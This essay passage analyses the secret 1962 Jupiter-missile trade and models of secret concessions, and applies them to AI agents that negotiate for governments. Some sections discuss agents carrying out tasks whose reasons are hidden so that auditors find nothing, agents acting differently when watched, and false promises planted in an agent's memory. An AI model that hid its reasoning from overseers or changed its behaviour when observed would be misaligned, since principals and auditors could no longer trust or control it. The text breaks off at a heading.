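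Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had met in Nassau in December 1962 to settle a dispute over Britain's nuclear weapons. The State and Defense Departments set up a steering group to carry out the Nassau decisions and also gave it responsibility for the Jupiter missiles. *Minutes of Second Meeting* (1963), from the Steering Group on Implementing the Nassau Decisions, lists twenty officials at the meeting on 3 January. Bundy was the only one who knew of the promise.

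The group was considering a paper that avoided the word "withdrawal" and used "replace" instead. The paper also set a deadline of 1 April, about five months after Khrushchev's announcement. The group agreed to remove the date from the paper, treat it as an internal American deadline, and not mention it to the Italians or the Turks. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, was helping to protect the secret concession without having been told about it. He wanted to "go to the mat" to keep dates out of the discussions altogether because, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he feared that they would suggest a "deal" or sound like an "ultimatum".

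Robert Kennedy had promised to remove only the fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, but the United States also removed the thirty in Italy. The National Security Archive concludes that Washington had to do this to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. It would also have been hard to call the Jupiter obsolete in one country and keep it in another. Italy's government was fairly willing to give up the missiles, and Washington offered it newer Sergeant missiles to replace its old Corporals.

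In his *Letter to the Honorable Giulio Andreotti* (1963), dated 5 January, McNamara told the Italian defence minister that the Polaris force would be on station by 1 April to replace the Jupiters. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1327* (1963), Andreotti asked the American ambassador four days later how much the date mattered, and the ambassador replied only that Washington wanted to act "as soon as possible". The ambassador reported that Andreotti would have preferred a later removal, to keep the missiles out of an election campaign.

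On 17 January the U.S. Embassy in Rome (1963) reported suspicions Kissinger had heard there, some of them prompted by the timing. President Antonio Segni was annoyed that Washington had apparently made the decision during the Cuban crisis and told Italy only three months later. Rusk had the State Department remind American ambassadors in Europe that Kissinger had no official role and that they should not help him meet senior officials. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1411* (1963) suggests that Rusk did not want other State Department staff, including code clerks, to read the embassy's report.

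The Soviets needed a date to know whether Kennedy was keeping his promise. The date looked odd to the Italians, because a government replacing an obsolete weapon seldom has to finish by a particular day. A promise to remove the missiles "next year" would have attracted less notice in Rome, but Khrushchev would have had to wait much longer before he could call it broken.

### What Turkey wanted

When McNamara first raised the withdrawal, his Turkish counterpart, İlhami Sancar, complained that it would leave Turkey in a condition of "aloneness", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Turkey announced on 23 January that it had accepted the replacement, which gave Moscow some public evidence that the promise was being kept. But Foreign Minister Feridun Erkin warned the American ambassador, Raymond Hare, that the Turkish military had the "final word".

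Sancar asked for Turkish sailors on the Polaris submarines, and for nuclear weapons for Turkey's F-100 aircraft before the Jupiter missiles left. Washington refused to include Turkish sailors in the crews. It offered early delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers, which a State Department message called a "carrot", but withheld a firm delivery date until the talks succeeded. McNaughton told the steering group that delivering the aircraft by May would mean taking planes from Taiwan, Norway, Denmark and Greece. Nash reports a six-month delay for Taiwan.

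A planned cut in American military aid nearly upset the negotiations. The administration intended to give Turkey $120 million, which one official warned would look to Turkish generals like a "sudden and catastrophic decline". In March McNamara sent General Robert Wood to Ankara. After Wood had left Washington, the State Department authorised him to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the following year, but told him not to mention any sums. An official who travelled with him reported that the Turkish military would not stall. The record of Wood's talks with the generals is still secret.

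Washington might have had to compensate Turkey for an open withdrawal too, but secrecy made the bargaining harder because Hare could not explain why speed mattered so much. While reading a letter from McNamara, Erkin told Hare of a well-founded "general uneasiness" in Turkey that "things may be happening which affect Turkey" without its government's knowledge.

### Dismantling the missiles

The Air Force named its operations to remove the Jupiter missiles Pot Pie I, for Italy, and Pot Pie II, for Turkey. Its plan called for crews to take the missiles apart until they were "unidentifiable" and to send the warheads and guidance systems back to the United States. The last Jupiter in Italy was dismantled by 23 April, a day before the last one in Turkey came down. The promised removal had taken almost six months, about four weeks longer than Robert Kennedy's longest estimate.

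Officials managed the appearance of the work as carefully as its timing. *Memorandum from John McNaughton, General Counsel, Department of Defense, to McGeorge Bundy* (1963) proposed keeping photographers away from the sites but letting them photograph the missiles in transit. It also aimed to discourage "erroneous comparisons with Cuba". The State Department worried that too much secrecy would create an "air of mystery". The *Sam Houston*, a Polaris submarine, arrived at the Turkish port of Izmir on 14 April, the day before dismantling began in Turkey. A headline in Ankara announced that the submarine that scared the Soviets was in Izmir.

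Most newspapers and members of Congress accepted the explanation. Senator Barry Goldwater asked in the Senate whether the removals were part of a deal over Cuba, but few others pressed the point. Air Force leaders were the most suspicious, because they knew that contractors had finished building the Turkish sites only in December 1962. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, hinted to Congress that "other factors" had affected the decision. Another general said years later, "We lost our fannies on that Cuban deal." The delay and the modernisation explanation convinced most outside observers but did little to persuade people who knew how new the missiles were.

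Nash credits the administration with a skilful and lucky operation, but says one drawback was the years of work it took to deceive allies, Congress and the public. He also notes that the United States had bargained away part of its smaller allies' security without asking them. Still, he thinks the men who made the trade may have been right to consider this a small sacrifice for ending the crisis.

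### An agent that may not last five months

Everyone who had to keep the promise to Dobrynin was still in office when the last Jupiter came down. An AI agent might not be. If a government has a 20% chance of replacing its agent each month, the chance that the same agent is still working after five months is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Over the six months that the removal actually took, it falls to 26%. A promise that depends on one agent's intentions would usually lapse in that time, so the promise has to bind the principal. The other side should also want to hear it from the principal, or from someone who can show that the principal has approved it.

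The principal's next agent still needs to know what to do, and it will inherit only stored text from the old one. Suppose the old agent leaves a full note, saying that the missiles must go by April because of a private promise to Moscow. The new agent can carry out the promise sensibly, but the note is the kind of written evidence that Robert Kennedy tried to avoid. The old agent could instead leave only the instruction to remove the missiles by April. That would hide the deal from anyone who stole the note, but the new agent might treat the date as unimportant. Faced with Turkish objections and a bill for extra aid, it could reasonably recommend waiting a year.

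In 1963, people such as Kennedy and McNamara kept the reasons to themselves and had the authority to insist on implementation. A government using AI agents could divide the knowledge in the same way, with a few officials remembering the promise and the agents given only the task.

The new agent would also have to verify that the note was genuine. A hostile insider could plant a false promise in its memory to trick it into making a concession. The government could protect its notes with the shared-key codes described earlier.

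None of this stops the principal from changing its mind. Kennedy could have cancelled the removal in February 1963, and McNaughton would have had no grounds to object. Neither would a principal-transparent agent. If a government built an agent that went ahead against orders, the government's promises would be easier to believe, but it would have lost control of part of its foreign policy. It also could not back out if circumstances changed, for example if Soviet missiles returned to Cuba.

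### Commitments that another AI could check

AI agents may eventually be able to prove more about their intentions than Robert Kennedy could. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. Before a time T, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways. T is the moment when each knows the single procedure, or program, that the other has committed to. After T, they exchange demands and say what they will do if the talks fail. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each takes its outside option, such as walking away or starting a conflict.

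A program can respond to the other side's program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. An agent could similarly commit to a delayed concession, such as removing missiles by April if the other side removes its own by December and says nothing in the meantime.

DiGiovanni suggests several ways AIs might make commitments that others can verify. An agent might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory (a set of rules for choosing between actions). Developers might write strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model spec that outsiders can audit. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might show whether it really holds a commitment.

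A secret concession is hard to verify, because a spec that mentioned the Jupiters would reveal the deal to everyone who audited it. A government might do better to commit publicly to a general rule, such as that each new agent will honour any promise its predecessor made with the government's approval. A rival could then check the rule while the list of promises stayed private, but it would have to trust that the promise made to it was on the list.

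The model assumes that agents make only fully credible commitments and have no private information. It also covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out how a broken promise affects an agent's reputation with others. DiGiovanni acknowledges these simplifications, but does not expect imperfect credibility or private information to change much about which measures are most promising for preventing AI conflict. Both matter a great deal to a delayed secret concession. Khrushchev could not verify Kennedy's intentions and did not know how hard Kennedy would push Turkey. Kennedy's main reason to keep his promise was that breaking it would have spoiled future dealings. The model also leaves out the strategic choices of the humans who develop the agents, so it does not address what happens when a principal overrides a commitment its agent has made.

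### Escrow

Another way to secure a promise is escrow, in which a third party holds the promised money or property, out of the promiser's reach, and releases it when someone certifies that the agreed conditions have been met. The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981, when Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage. The United States transferred almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, and the bank then released the money as the two governments had agreed, so neither had to act first and trust the other to follow.

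Software could do much of this automatically. It would suit concessions such as money, data or access to a computer system, which a program can hold and hand over by itself. A program can't dismantle a missile, but a government could deposit a sum that it would lose if the missiles were still there on the agreed date. In the earlier example, where C = 3, R = 2 and nobody is likely to believe a disclosure, a deposit worth more than 1 would make delivery the better choice.

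The deposit might reveal the deal. The 1981 arrangement involved banks and officials in several countries, and the governments announced it. A secret version would still need an account, a transfer and someone to confirm delivery, and a public blockchain would keep a permanent record of the payment even if it did not name the governments. The program would also have to contain the deadline, the detail that aroused suspicion in Rome.

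Automatic release also means that the conceding side can no longer withhold delivery if the other side reveals the deal. The two governments could tell the program to cancel the deal after a leak, but it would be hard for any program to establish who had leaked. A third country that disliked the deal could then cancel it by exposing it, and so could the conceding side if it came to regret the bargain more than it feared the embarrassment.

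### Carrying out a task without knowing why

McNaughton's example suggests that subordinate AI agents could carry out a concession without knowing that one had been made. One could schedule the submarines, another could draft the letters to Ankara, and a third could find the aircraft. Each would have a real task and a true but incomplete reason for it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to follow reasonable instructions without being told why, much as a new employee would.

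A capable agent might work out the reason anyway, as the Air Force generals did from the timing alone. An agent helping with the press arrangements would also have seen the instruction to avoid comparisons with Cuba, and an agent with access to the whole file could connect that instruction to the timing in seconds. Dividing the work among agents that cannot read each other's files would reduce this risk but make coordination harder. The steering group faced the same tradeoff in January 1963, when one member asked the others to keep papers out of the "Eyes Only" category where possible to make them easier to distribute.

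An auditor reading the steering group's papers would have found no mention of a promise to Moscow, only a deadline with no stated reason, an agreement to hide the deadline from the two allies concerned, and a preference for the word "replace". Other files would have shown aircraft diverted from four countries and $30 million in restored aid to speed up the removal of missiles whose sites were barely finished. Some papers would have misled the auditor. Rusk, who knew of the promise, signed a memorandum that referred to a "later time" for the Jupiters. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's view, his signature would have placated two officials who did not know of the promise, including Weiss.

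The auditor would next ask why the date mattered. McNaughton could have answered truthfully that he did not know and that McNamara had refused to tell him. An honest AI agent in his place would give the same answer, and its log would show who had set the deadline. If each agent named whoever had instructed it, the auditor would soon trace the instruction to McNamara. He could have offered modernisation as the reason, which was true but incomplete. If the auditor then asked whether there was any other reason, McNamara would have had to lie, refuse to answer, or tell an outsider what he and the president had kept from the vice president.

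## Why settlement could be harder without secrecy

A government that cannot keep a secret from auditors, courts or the next officeholder has to assume that any concession it makes will come out. Some crises might then have no settlement that both sides would accept. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Some terms that would settle a crisis carry an exposure cost for at least one side.
2. Keeping those terms secret lowers the cost that side can expect to pay.
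3. No other term would settle the crisis without a similar cost.
4. So without secrecy, some crises have no settlement that both sides prefer to conflict.

The conclusion also depends on how much a public concession would hurt a leader compared with fighting. A leader who would lose a city by refusing will probably concede in public if doing so loses only a few votes.

### When exposure closes the bargaining range

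A small addition to the basic bargaining model makes that comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, since nobody could measure these quantities in a real crisis. Let A be the two sides' exposure costs added together, in the same units as the disputed prize, and let r be the probability of exposure. Suppose for simplicity that D makes the secret concession and bears all of A. A settlement that gives D a share x is then worth x − rA to it, so D prefers settling to war when x is greater than p − c_D + rA. S still accepts anything that leaves D with less than p + c_S. The bargaining range becomes

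p − c_D + rA < x < p + c_S,

and its width is c_D + c_S − rA. A settlement exists only if

rA ≤ c_D + c_S.

In the even contest described earlier, war costs total 0.2 and S will leave D with at most 0.6. Let A = 0.25. If exposure is certain, D needs at least 0.65, so no division satisfies both sides. If the probability of exposure, r, is 0.3, D needs only 0.475, and both sides would accept any share for D between 0.475 and 0.6. Settlement becomes impossible only when r exceeds 0.8, so in this example the two sides can settle even if the concession is fairly likely to be exposed.

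The risk of embarrassing exposure also moves the range in D's favour, because S has to compensate D for it. D therefore has a reason to exaggerate how badly its voters or allies would react. Robert Kennedy may have done this when he warned about NATO, although he was asking for silence, not better terms.

The condition is easiest to meet when war would be catastrophic, which makes 1962 an awkward example. Embarrassment over fifteen obsolete missiles was trivial next to a nuclear war, but refusing a deal on 27 October would have brought only a risk of war. Suppose refusal leads to war with probability w and otherwise leads, on average, to the same division without a fight. The two sides together then expect to lose only w(c_D + c_S) by refusing. With w = 0.3 that is 0.06, which is less than the expected loss from exposure of 0.075 when r = 0.3. A leader could sensibly refuse terms he would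 accept if the alternative were certain war, and gamble that the other side will give way first.

### Whether audiences punish concessions

Most research on how audiences punish leaders concerns leaders who make a threat and then back down. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans about a fictional country that wanted the United States to give up a military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others he made no threat. The share of participants who thought his own people approved of him was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about the same whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship.

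These participants were guessing how foreigners would judge a leader who had broken his word. Kennedy's position was partly similar, but the same trade might harm a leader's reputation much less if he had taken no public stand.

Audiences may also be more forgiving than theorists usually suppose. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, drops the common assumption that citizens always punish a leader who breaks a public commitment, and models when they do. Voters who believe that a trade prevented a war have little reason to punish the leader who made it. Kennedy thought that Khrushchev's proposal would look fair to any rational man, which suggests that he could have defended it in public, though doing so would have done some damage.

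The costs that matter are the leader's, and these may differ a lot from the country's. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) shows that, whatever procedure the two sides bargain by, political bias (a difference between a leader's interests and the citizens') affects the scope for peace because it changes how much a state can demand by threatening war. Suppose D's leader feels only half of his country's war costs but all of the exposure cost. In the example, total war costs fall to 0.15, and the range closes once r passes 0.6 instead of 0.8. Secrecy is therefore most useful to leaders who would suffer more from a scandal than from a war.

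### Whether secrecy lowers the cost

Hiding a concession lowers the chance that an audience learns of it, but may raise the penalty if one does. Suppose D loses 0.5 if a hidden deal is exposed, because voters resent the deception as well as the concession, but only 0.25 from an open deal. If the chance of exposure, r, is 0.3, D's expected loss from hiding the deal is 0.15, and the bargaining range shrinks to 0.05. The range closes once r passes 0.4, and at r = 0.5 D expects to lose as much by hiding the deal as by announcing it. An agent with a poor record of keeping secrets could easily make a hidden concession worse for D than an open one.

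Some deals also need approval from the people the negotiators hid them from. A Tufts University report on an event about diplomacy between the United States, Russia and Ukraine describes protected early talks as a way to widen the zone of possible agreement and build trust on taboo subjects. But if secrecy lasts too long, audiences may feel blindsided and ratification can falter. Secret talks are also prone to leaks, true or false, from people who want to influence them. Kennedy avoided the ratification problem because he could remove the Jupiters without a vote in Congress. A promise to change a border or lift a sanction written into law would be much harder to keep secret until it was carried out.

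Exposure matters only while it can still hurt somebody. Kennedy had been dead for twenty-five years when Sorensen admitted the trade in 1989, so exposure could no longer lose him an election. A leader who cares mainly about his own time in office can therefore treat r as the chance of exposure in the next few years and leave any later exposure to his successors. Even in those years, secrecy does not fully protect him, because an audience may punish a leader on suspicion, as in Joseph and Malis's model of cover stories.

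### Whether another term could replace the secret one

When D needs 0.65 and S will give at most 0.6, S cannot close the gap by offering more of the disputed prize, or money, or anything else that is worth as much to S as to D. S would have to find something worth at least 0.05 more to D than to S, or the two sides would have to make the concession less embarrassing.

Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was useful because Khrushchev could tell the world that he had saved the island, and Washington gave up little if it had no intention of invading. Historians still disagree about whether the pledge alone would have been enough. The 1962 settlement therefore does not prove that the secret promise about Turkey was irreplaceable, and it is hard to see how any single case could, because nobody can list all the terms that the negotiators failed to consider.

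This is the weakest step in the argument if the two sides have months to talk, but it is stronger if they have only one evening. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer by the next day, and a concession both governments already understood had an obvious advantage over one that someone still had to devise.

### Private threats

Formal models of public and private diplomacy give the argument some support, but the main ones cover threats, commitments and reassurance, not secret concessions. Applying each of them to a secret concession requires a further assumption.

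The usual theory of audience costs implies that a leader should threaten in public, because no one at home will punish the leader for abandoning a private threat. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which the threatened leader also has a domestic audience. In this model, a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. Although the target is less sure that the threat is real, it can back down without being punished at home.

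A made-up example shows how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose the target loses 2 by giving way, another 2 if it is seen to give way, and 5 if there is a war. If the threat is public and the target fully believes it, the target loses 4 by giving way and 5 by refusing, so it gives way. If the threat is private and the target thinks it only 60% likely to be carried out, the target loses 2 by giving way and expects to lose 3 by refusing, so it again gives way. If being seen to give way meant losing another 4 instead of 2, the target would lose 6 by giving way to the public threat and so would refuse, but the private threat would still work.

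Kurizaki illustrates the logic with the Alaska Boundary Dispute between the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations. Before a tribunal settled the dispute in 1903, President Theodore Roosevelt privately warned the British government that he would impose the American line if the tribunal failed to agree. Britain's judge sided with the Americans on the main questions, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the decision. Because the warning was private, Britain did not appear to be surrendering to a threat, but Canadians could still see the outcome and were furious.

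In the Alaska case, the threat was private but the outcome was public. In 1962, Khrushchev made his demand publicly and Kennedy hid his agreement to it. Kurizaki's result extends to Kennedy's case only if hiding a concession protects a leader as effectively as hiding a threat. That seems likely while the concession stays hidden, but unlike a private threat, a concession eventually has to be delivered.

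### Public commitments

Leaders can also create exposure costs deliberately. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) models a crisis in which both sides know each other's strength and costs and can divide the disputed prize in any proportion. Each leader may first promise the public a certain share, and is then punished at home for accepting less. This gives the leader leverage, because the other side must offer more to make settlement attractive.

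In the even contest, D would settle for 0.4. If D's leader promises voters 0.55 and would rather fight than break the promise, S has to offer 0.55 to avoid war. S can still accept this because its limit is 0.6. But S's leader can make the same kind of commitment. If he also promises his public 0.55, the two promises add up to more than the whole prize, and the bargaining range that existed before them is gone. Tarar and Leventoğlu find that when both sides use commitments in this way, war becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither leader can do better by changing course alone.

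A secret concession could help the two leaders out of this position. One of them could accept public terms that appear to honour his promise and secretly give something back, which would reduce the penalty he expects for breaking his promise from A to rA. This reduction is not part of Tarar and Leventoğlu's model. It requires an audience that judges its leader by the public terms and a rival willing to accept part of its gain in a form it cannot boast about. Khrushchev accepted a concession in this form, though he lost prestige by doing so.

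### Reassurance and leaks

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies private messages meant to reassure an opponent. In its model, two groups meet repeatedly, and each time one member of each group chooses between restraint and conflict. Some groups are "bad" and always fight. "Normal" groups prefer peace if they expect the other side to hold back. Before acting, the older of the two players can pay to send the younger one a private reassurance. Each older player has a single memory of how the other side behaved last time, and it may be wrong.

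A normal player gets 1 from mutual restraint, 0 from mutual conflict, g from attacking an opponent who holds back, and −ℓ from holding back while the opponent attacks. Here g is between 0 and 1. The player should hold back if the opponent is likely to do so with a probability of at least

ℓ / (1 + ℓ − g).

With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, the required confidence is two-thirds. Reassurance works by raising the younger player's confidence to this level. If sending the message means giving up too much, nobody sends it, and if it means giving up too little, bad groups copy it and even normal players may send it and then attack. Between these extremes, private reassurance makes two normal groups less likely to start fighting. It does not shorten a fight that has begun, which in this model ends only when someone mistakes an attack for restraint.

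Any chance of a leak can change the result completely, because the same conditions can then lead to two different futures. The public may learn of a reassurance that led to peace, after which the groups keep the peace, or of one that failed, after which they never trust each other again. Which future occurs depends on how people interpret the leak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better where audiences can agree to treat one success as grounds for trust, and that private back-channels are better where they cannot.

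Applying this to 1962 means treating Kennedy's promise as a reassurance that he meant no harm, which fits the model imperfectly. A sender in the model incurs a loss when sending the message, whereas Kennedy would incur his months later. The model also has no audience that punishes a leader for reassuring an enemy, so leaks do harm only by reducing trust between the groups. The harm Kennedy feared from exposure would be an additional reason for secrecy.

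The result about failed reassurances matters for AI agents that keep logs. A person whose private overture fails may never mention it again. An agent could make dozens of overtures in an afternoon, most of them unsuccessful, and its log would contain every one. A government could have good reason to keep those failed offers private even if it had nothing to fear from exposure of the final deal.

### The case for publicity

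The opposing theory holds that audience costs make threats credible, and that public statements prevent wars by showing how determined a leader is. Fearon used Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade as an example in his 1994 article on audience costs.

On this view, the ability to concede in secret weakens a leader's public threats, because an opponent who knows that the leader can retreat unseen will discount them. With A = 0.25 and r = 0.3, the penalty behind such a threat falls from 0.25 to 0.075. Secrecy keeps the bargaining range open, but it also makes it harder for a determined leader to prove his resolve.

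Some evidence suggests that onlookers take public threats seriously. In the experiment by Takei and colleagues, a threat raised the share of participants who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points when the threatening country was a democracy and 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship. But people might take a threat seriously for reasons other than the leader's fear of domestic punishment, and the participants were ordinary Americans, not heads of government. Takei and colleagues also cite historical studies that found little sign that Khrushchev paid attention to Kennedy's domestic audience in 1962.

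A more basic objection is that public commitments may be a poor way to reveal resolve when the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, added private information to their model. Suppose S does not know whether D would get 0.4 or 0.48 from a war. The resolved D, which would get 0.48, wants to prove its resolve. But if it publicly commits to any share S would be willing to concede, an unresolved D will make the same commitment to get the same offer. The resolved D can distinguish itself only by demanding more than S's limit of 0.6, which leads to war even though S now knows that D is resolved.

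Publicity can still prevent some wars in this model without revealing whether D is resolved, because it can make a low offer less profitable for S. Suppose S thinks there is a 30% chance that D is resolved. Offering 0.48 satisfies either kind of D and leaves S with 0.52. Offering 0.4 leaves S with 0.6 if D accepts and 0.4 if D fights, which averages 0.54, so S makes the low offer and risks war. Now suppose that D, resolved or not, publicly commits to accept no less than 0.45. The low offer has to rise to 0.45, which leaves S with only 0.505 on average, so S offers 0.48 and there is no war.

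This benefit of publicity agrees with Leventoğlu and Tarar's 2005 finding that publicity sometimes helps a negotiator, because voters who punish broken commitments give their leader leverage abroad. The results of *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* are less encouraging about signalling. They imply that if a bargaining arrangement always avoids war, audience costs give leaders no reason to reveal private information within it. Audience costs mainly change who gains at home from a settlement.

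A leader can use both approaches in the same crisis. Kennedy announced the blockade on television and, through his brother, secretly offered to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Without secret concessions, he could still have made the broadcast, which could persuade Khrushchev but also make it harder for Kennedy to back down. He would have had one fewer way to do so.

### Who an AI agent's audiences are

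An AI agent has no voters or career to protect, but its principal still answers to voters and allies, so a concession made through an agent can still hurt the principal if it becomes public. A president might try to blame the software for an unpopular concession, but that excuse would fail if a log showed he had approved it.

Other agents are a further audience, because they may learn that this one yields under threat. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical extortioner with twenty targets. If one resists, carrying out the threat discourages the other nineteen from resisting, so the extortioner wants them to see the punishment. A target, by contrast, wants others to see it resist but wants its concessions hidden.

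A government that uses one agent in many disputes could lose a lot this way. Suppose it has fifty other negotiations under way and would lose 0.01 in each if its opponents learned that the agent gives way. The total loss would be 0.5, more than double the total war costs in the example, and the government would refuse to settle unless r was below 0.4. It might reduce the loss by retraining or replacing the agent, which a president with a reputation for weakness cannot do to himself. Its opponents would then have to find out whether the new agent was any tougher.

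Secrecy cannot hide a concession from the opponent who made the threat, and that opponent is the one best placed to try again. Secrecy may even protect an extortioner, because third parties cannot react to a confrontation they never hear about. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses a proposal to give an agent an extra goal, so that threats target that goal instead of what its principal values. In its model, the costs of carrying out a threat include third parties' reactions and damage to the threatener's reputation, and only the threatener knows how large these costs are.

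An agent could also change its behaviour depending on whether third parties are watching, as an agent's program can in DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining. It could insist on half of the disputed resource in public but accept less in private, which would give its opponent good reason to offer secret talks. But an agent could instead commit never to accept less than half, whoever is watching, in which case secrecy would make no difference.

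Many negotiations have no audience that would punish a concession. When Anthropic's employees let their agents trade belongings, no voter or ally cared if a seller lowered the price by a few dollars. In such cases A is zero, and the bargaining range is equally wide whether the deal is secret or public. Publishing the log afterwards doesn't prevent any settlements, as long as it stays closed until the talks are over so that neither agent can read the other's limit.

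## Evidence on whether secrecy helps settlement

In the formal models, secrecy can make a settlement possible when conceding openly would hurt a leader too much. The 1962 crisis may be an example, since Khrushchev announced his retreat the day after Robert Kennedy made the secret offer, but Khrushchev may have decided to retreat before he heard about it.

### What the Soviet leaders decided on 28 October

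*Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, contains brief notes of the Soviet Presidium's discussions that day. The notes begin with Khrushchev's statement that Soviet forces have orders to strike back if the Americans attack, and another that reads, in full, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." Khrushchev then dictates letters to Kennedy and Castro. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only later, under a second list of those present. That list has twelve names and does not include the foreign and defence ministers, who were among the eighteen on the first list.

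Read in order, the notes suggest that the Presidium agreed to withdraw the missiles before it discussed the American offer. But they give no times and do not follow the agenda's numbering, with item V coming before item II. Khrushchev could also have read Dobrynin's cable before the Presidium discussed it.

Events earlier that week also suggest that Khrushchev could have settled on 28 October without the removal of the Jupiters. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *As Seen by the US*, an undated chronology and not a strong source, he had decided by 25 October to remove at least some of the missiles from Cuba. His letter of 26 October offered to settle without asking for anything in Turkey. The next day he extended his demands to American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), though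 his public message mentioned only Turkey.

Historians disagree about how much the offer mattered. The National Security Archive treats Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin as a turning point in the crisis. The Wilson Center's summary of the Presidium notes puts more weight on fear, suggesting that Khrushchev probably assumed Kennedy's patience had run out and the crisis would either end or escalate beyond control. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who studied Soviet records in the 1990s, argued that Khrushchev had already decided to retreat and that the offer made retreating easier.

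Dobrynin's cable cannot settle the argument, because it conveyed Robert Kennedy's warning that little time was left as well as his offer. Oleg Troyanovsky, an aide to Khrushchev, later recalled that the report arrived while the Soviet leaders were meeting and added to their sense that they had to decide at once. So even if the cable changed Khrushchev's mind, it may have done so through the warning rather than the offer.

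Khrushchev's private letter to Kennedy linked the two withdrawals, but it is no better as evidence of whether the promise influenced him, because he had reason to make that link either way.

Even if Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw, the secret offer could have helped him carry out the decision. He had publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters a day earlier, and a colleague could have asked why he was dropping the demand for nothing. The notes record no such challenge, but they are too brief to rule one out.

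### The fallback at the United Nations

Kennedy may also have been willing to make the trade openly. In a 1987 letter to a conference on the crisis, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, Rusk revealed that Kennedy had prepared a way to do it. Kennedy told Rusk to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement in which U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, would propose removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier was to give Thant the statement only after a further signal from Washington, and Rusk wrote that "that step was never taken."

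Rusk was writing twenty-five years after the crisis, and nobody could ask Cordier about the call because he had died in 1975. But other evidence fits Rusk's account. On 20 October, before announcing the blockade, Kennedy told his advisers that if the Soviets raised the subject, the United States would at some point have to admit it was willing to take its missiles out of Turkey and Italy. It is unclear from the minutes whether he meant a public trade.

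By 27 October, according to the National Security Archive (2018), Kennedy and his closest advisers saw only two ways left to get the missiles out of Cuba: a military strike the following Tuesday or the trade Khrushchev had demanded. Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* shows that everyone at that day's meetings would have preferred a settlement that did not look like a trade. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy was at least preparing to accept a settlement even if it looked like a trade.

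That would put an open trade inside Kennedy's bargaining range. Secrecy would then have made the settlement less damaging for him, but he could have settled without it. Rusk thought Kennedy would not let the Jupiters stand in the way because they "were coming out in any event". This explains why Kennedy would not mind losing the missiles, but not how he expected to handle Turkey's anger.

The fallback also depended on hiding that Washington had written the proposal, which onlookers would have thought came from Thant. Kennedy could then have said he was answering a UN appeal, which would have been less embarrassing than accepting Khrushchev's terms. If an AI agent with a public log had dictated the statement to Cordier, everyone would have known it came from Washington.

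A rough calculation shows how the two disputes fit together. Suppose there was a 70% chance that Khrushchev would have accepted the no-invasion pledge alone. In the other 30% of cases, Kennedy would have needed to give up the Jupiters. If he would have done so openly four times out of five, then without secrecy the chance of no settlement was

0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

If he would have done so only half the time, it was 15%. These numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that Khrushchev would have accepted either an open or a secret trade. But they show that secrecy could have been worthwhile even if it probably wasn't needed, because without a settlement the United States might have attacked Cuba within days.

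### Negotiators who answer to constituents

Psychologists have tested a related idea in the laboratory by making some negotiators answer to constituents while others bargain only for themselves. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes one such experiment, which also varied the time pressure on negotiators. It used the payoffs of a game of chicken, in which each side gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way.

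Time pressure made people less competitive when they were negotiating only for themselves. But this effect depended on accountability, so a deadline can't be relied on to make negotiators less competitive when their constituents will judge the result. This caveat applies to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who faced a deadline and had people to answer to.

Other experiments have generally found that representatives bargain more competitively than people acting for themselves, because they feel pressure from those they represent. But in 1984 Orly Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt reported that this accountability led to worse agreements when the negotiators did not expect to cooperate with each other in future, and better ones when they did. The superpowers in 1962 were somewhere between these two cases, since they were enemies but knew they would have to keep dealing with each other over Berlin and nuclear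 tests.

These studies support the idea that an audience can make a negotiator less flexible. They are weaker evidence about secret concessions, because they vary whether the negotiator must answer to anyone, whereas a president who hides one term of a deal still has to defend the rest. The participants also had far less to lose than a leader facing war, and the threat of war might make even a closely watched negotiator more willing to compromise.

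### Whether governments believe private messages

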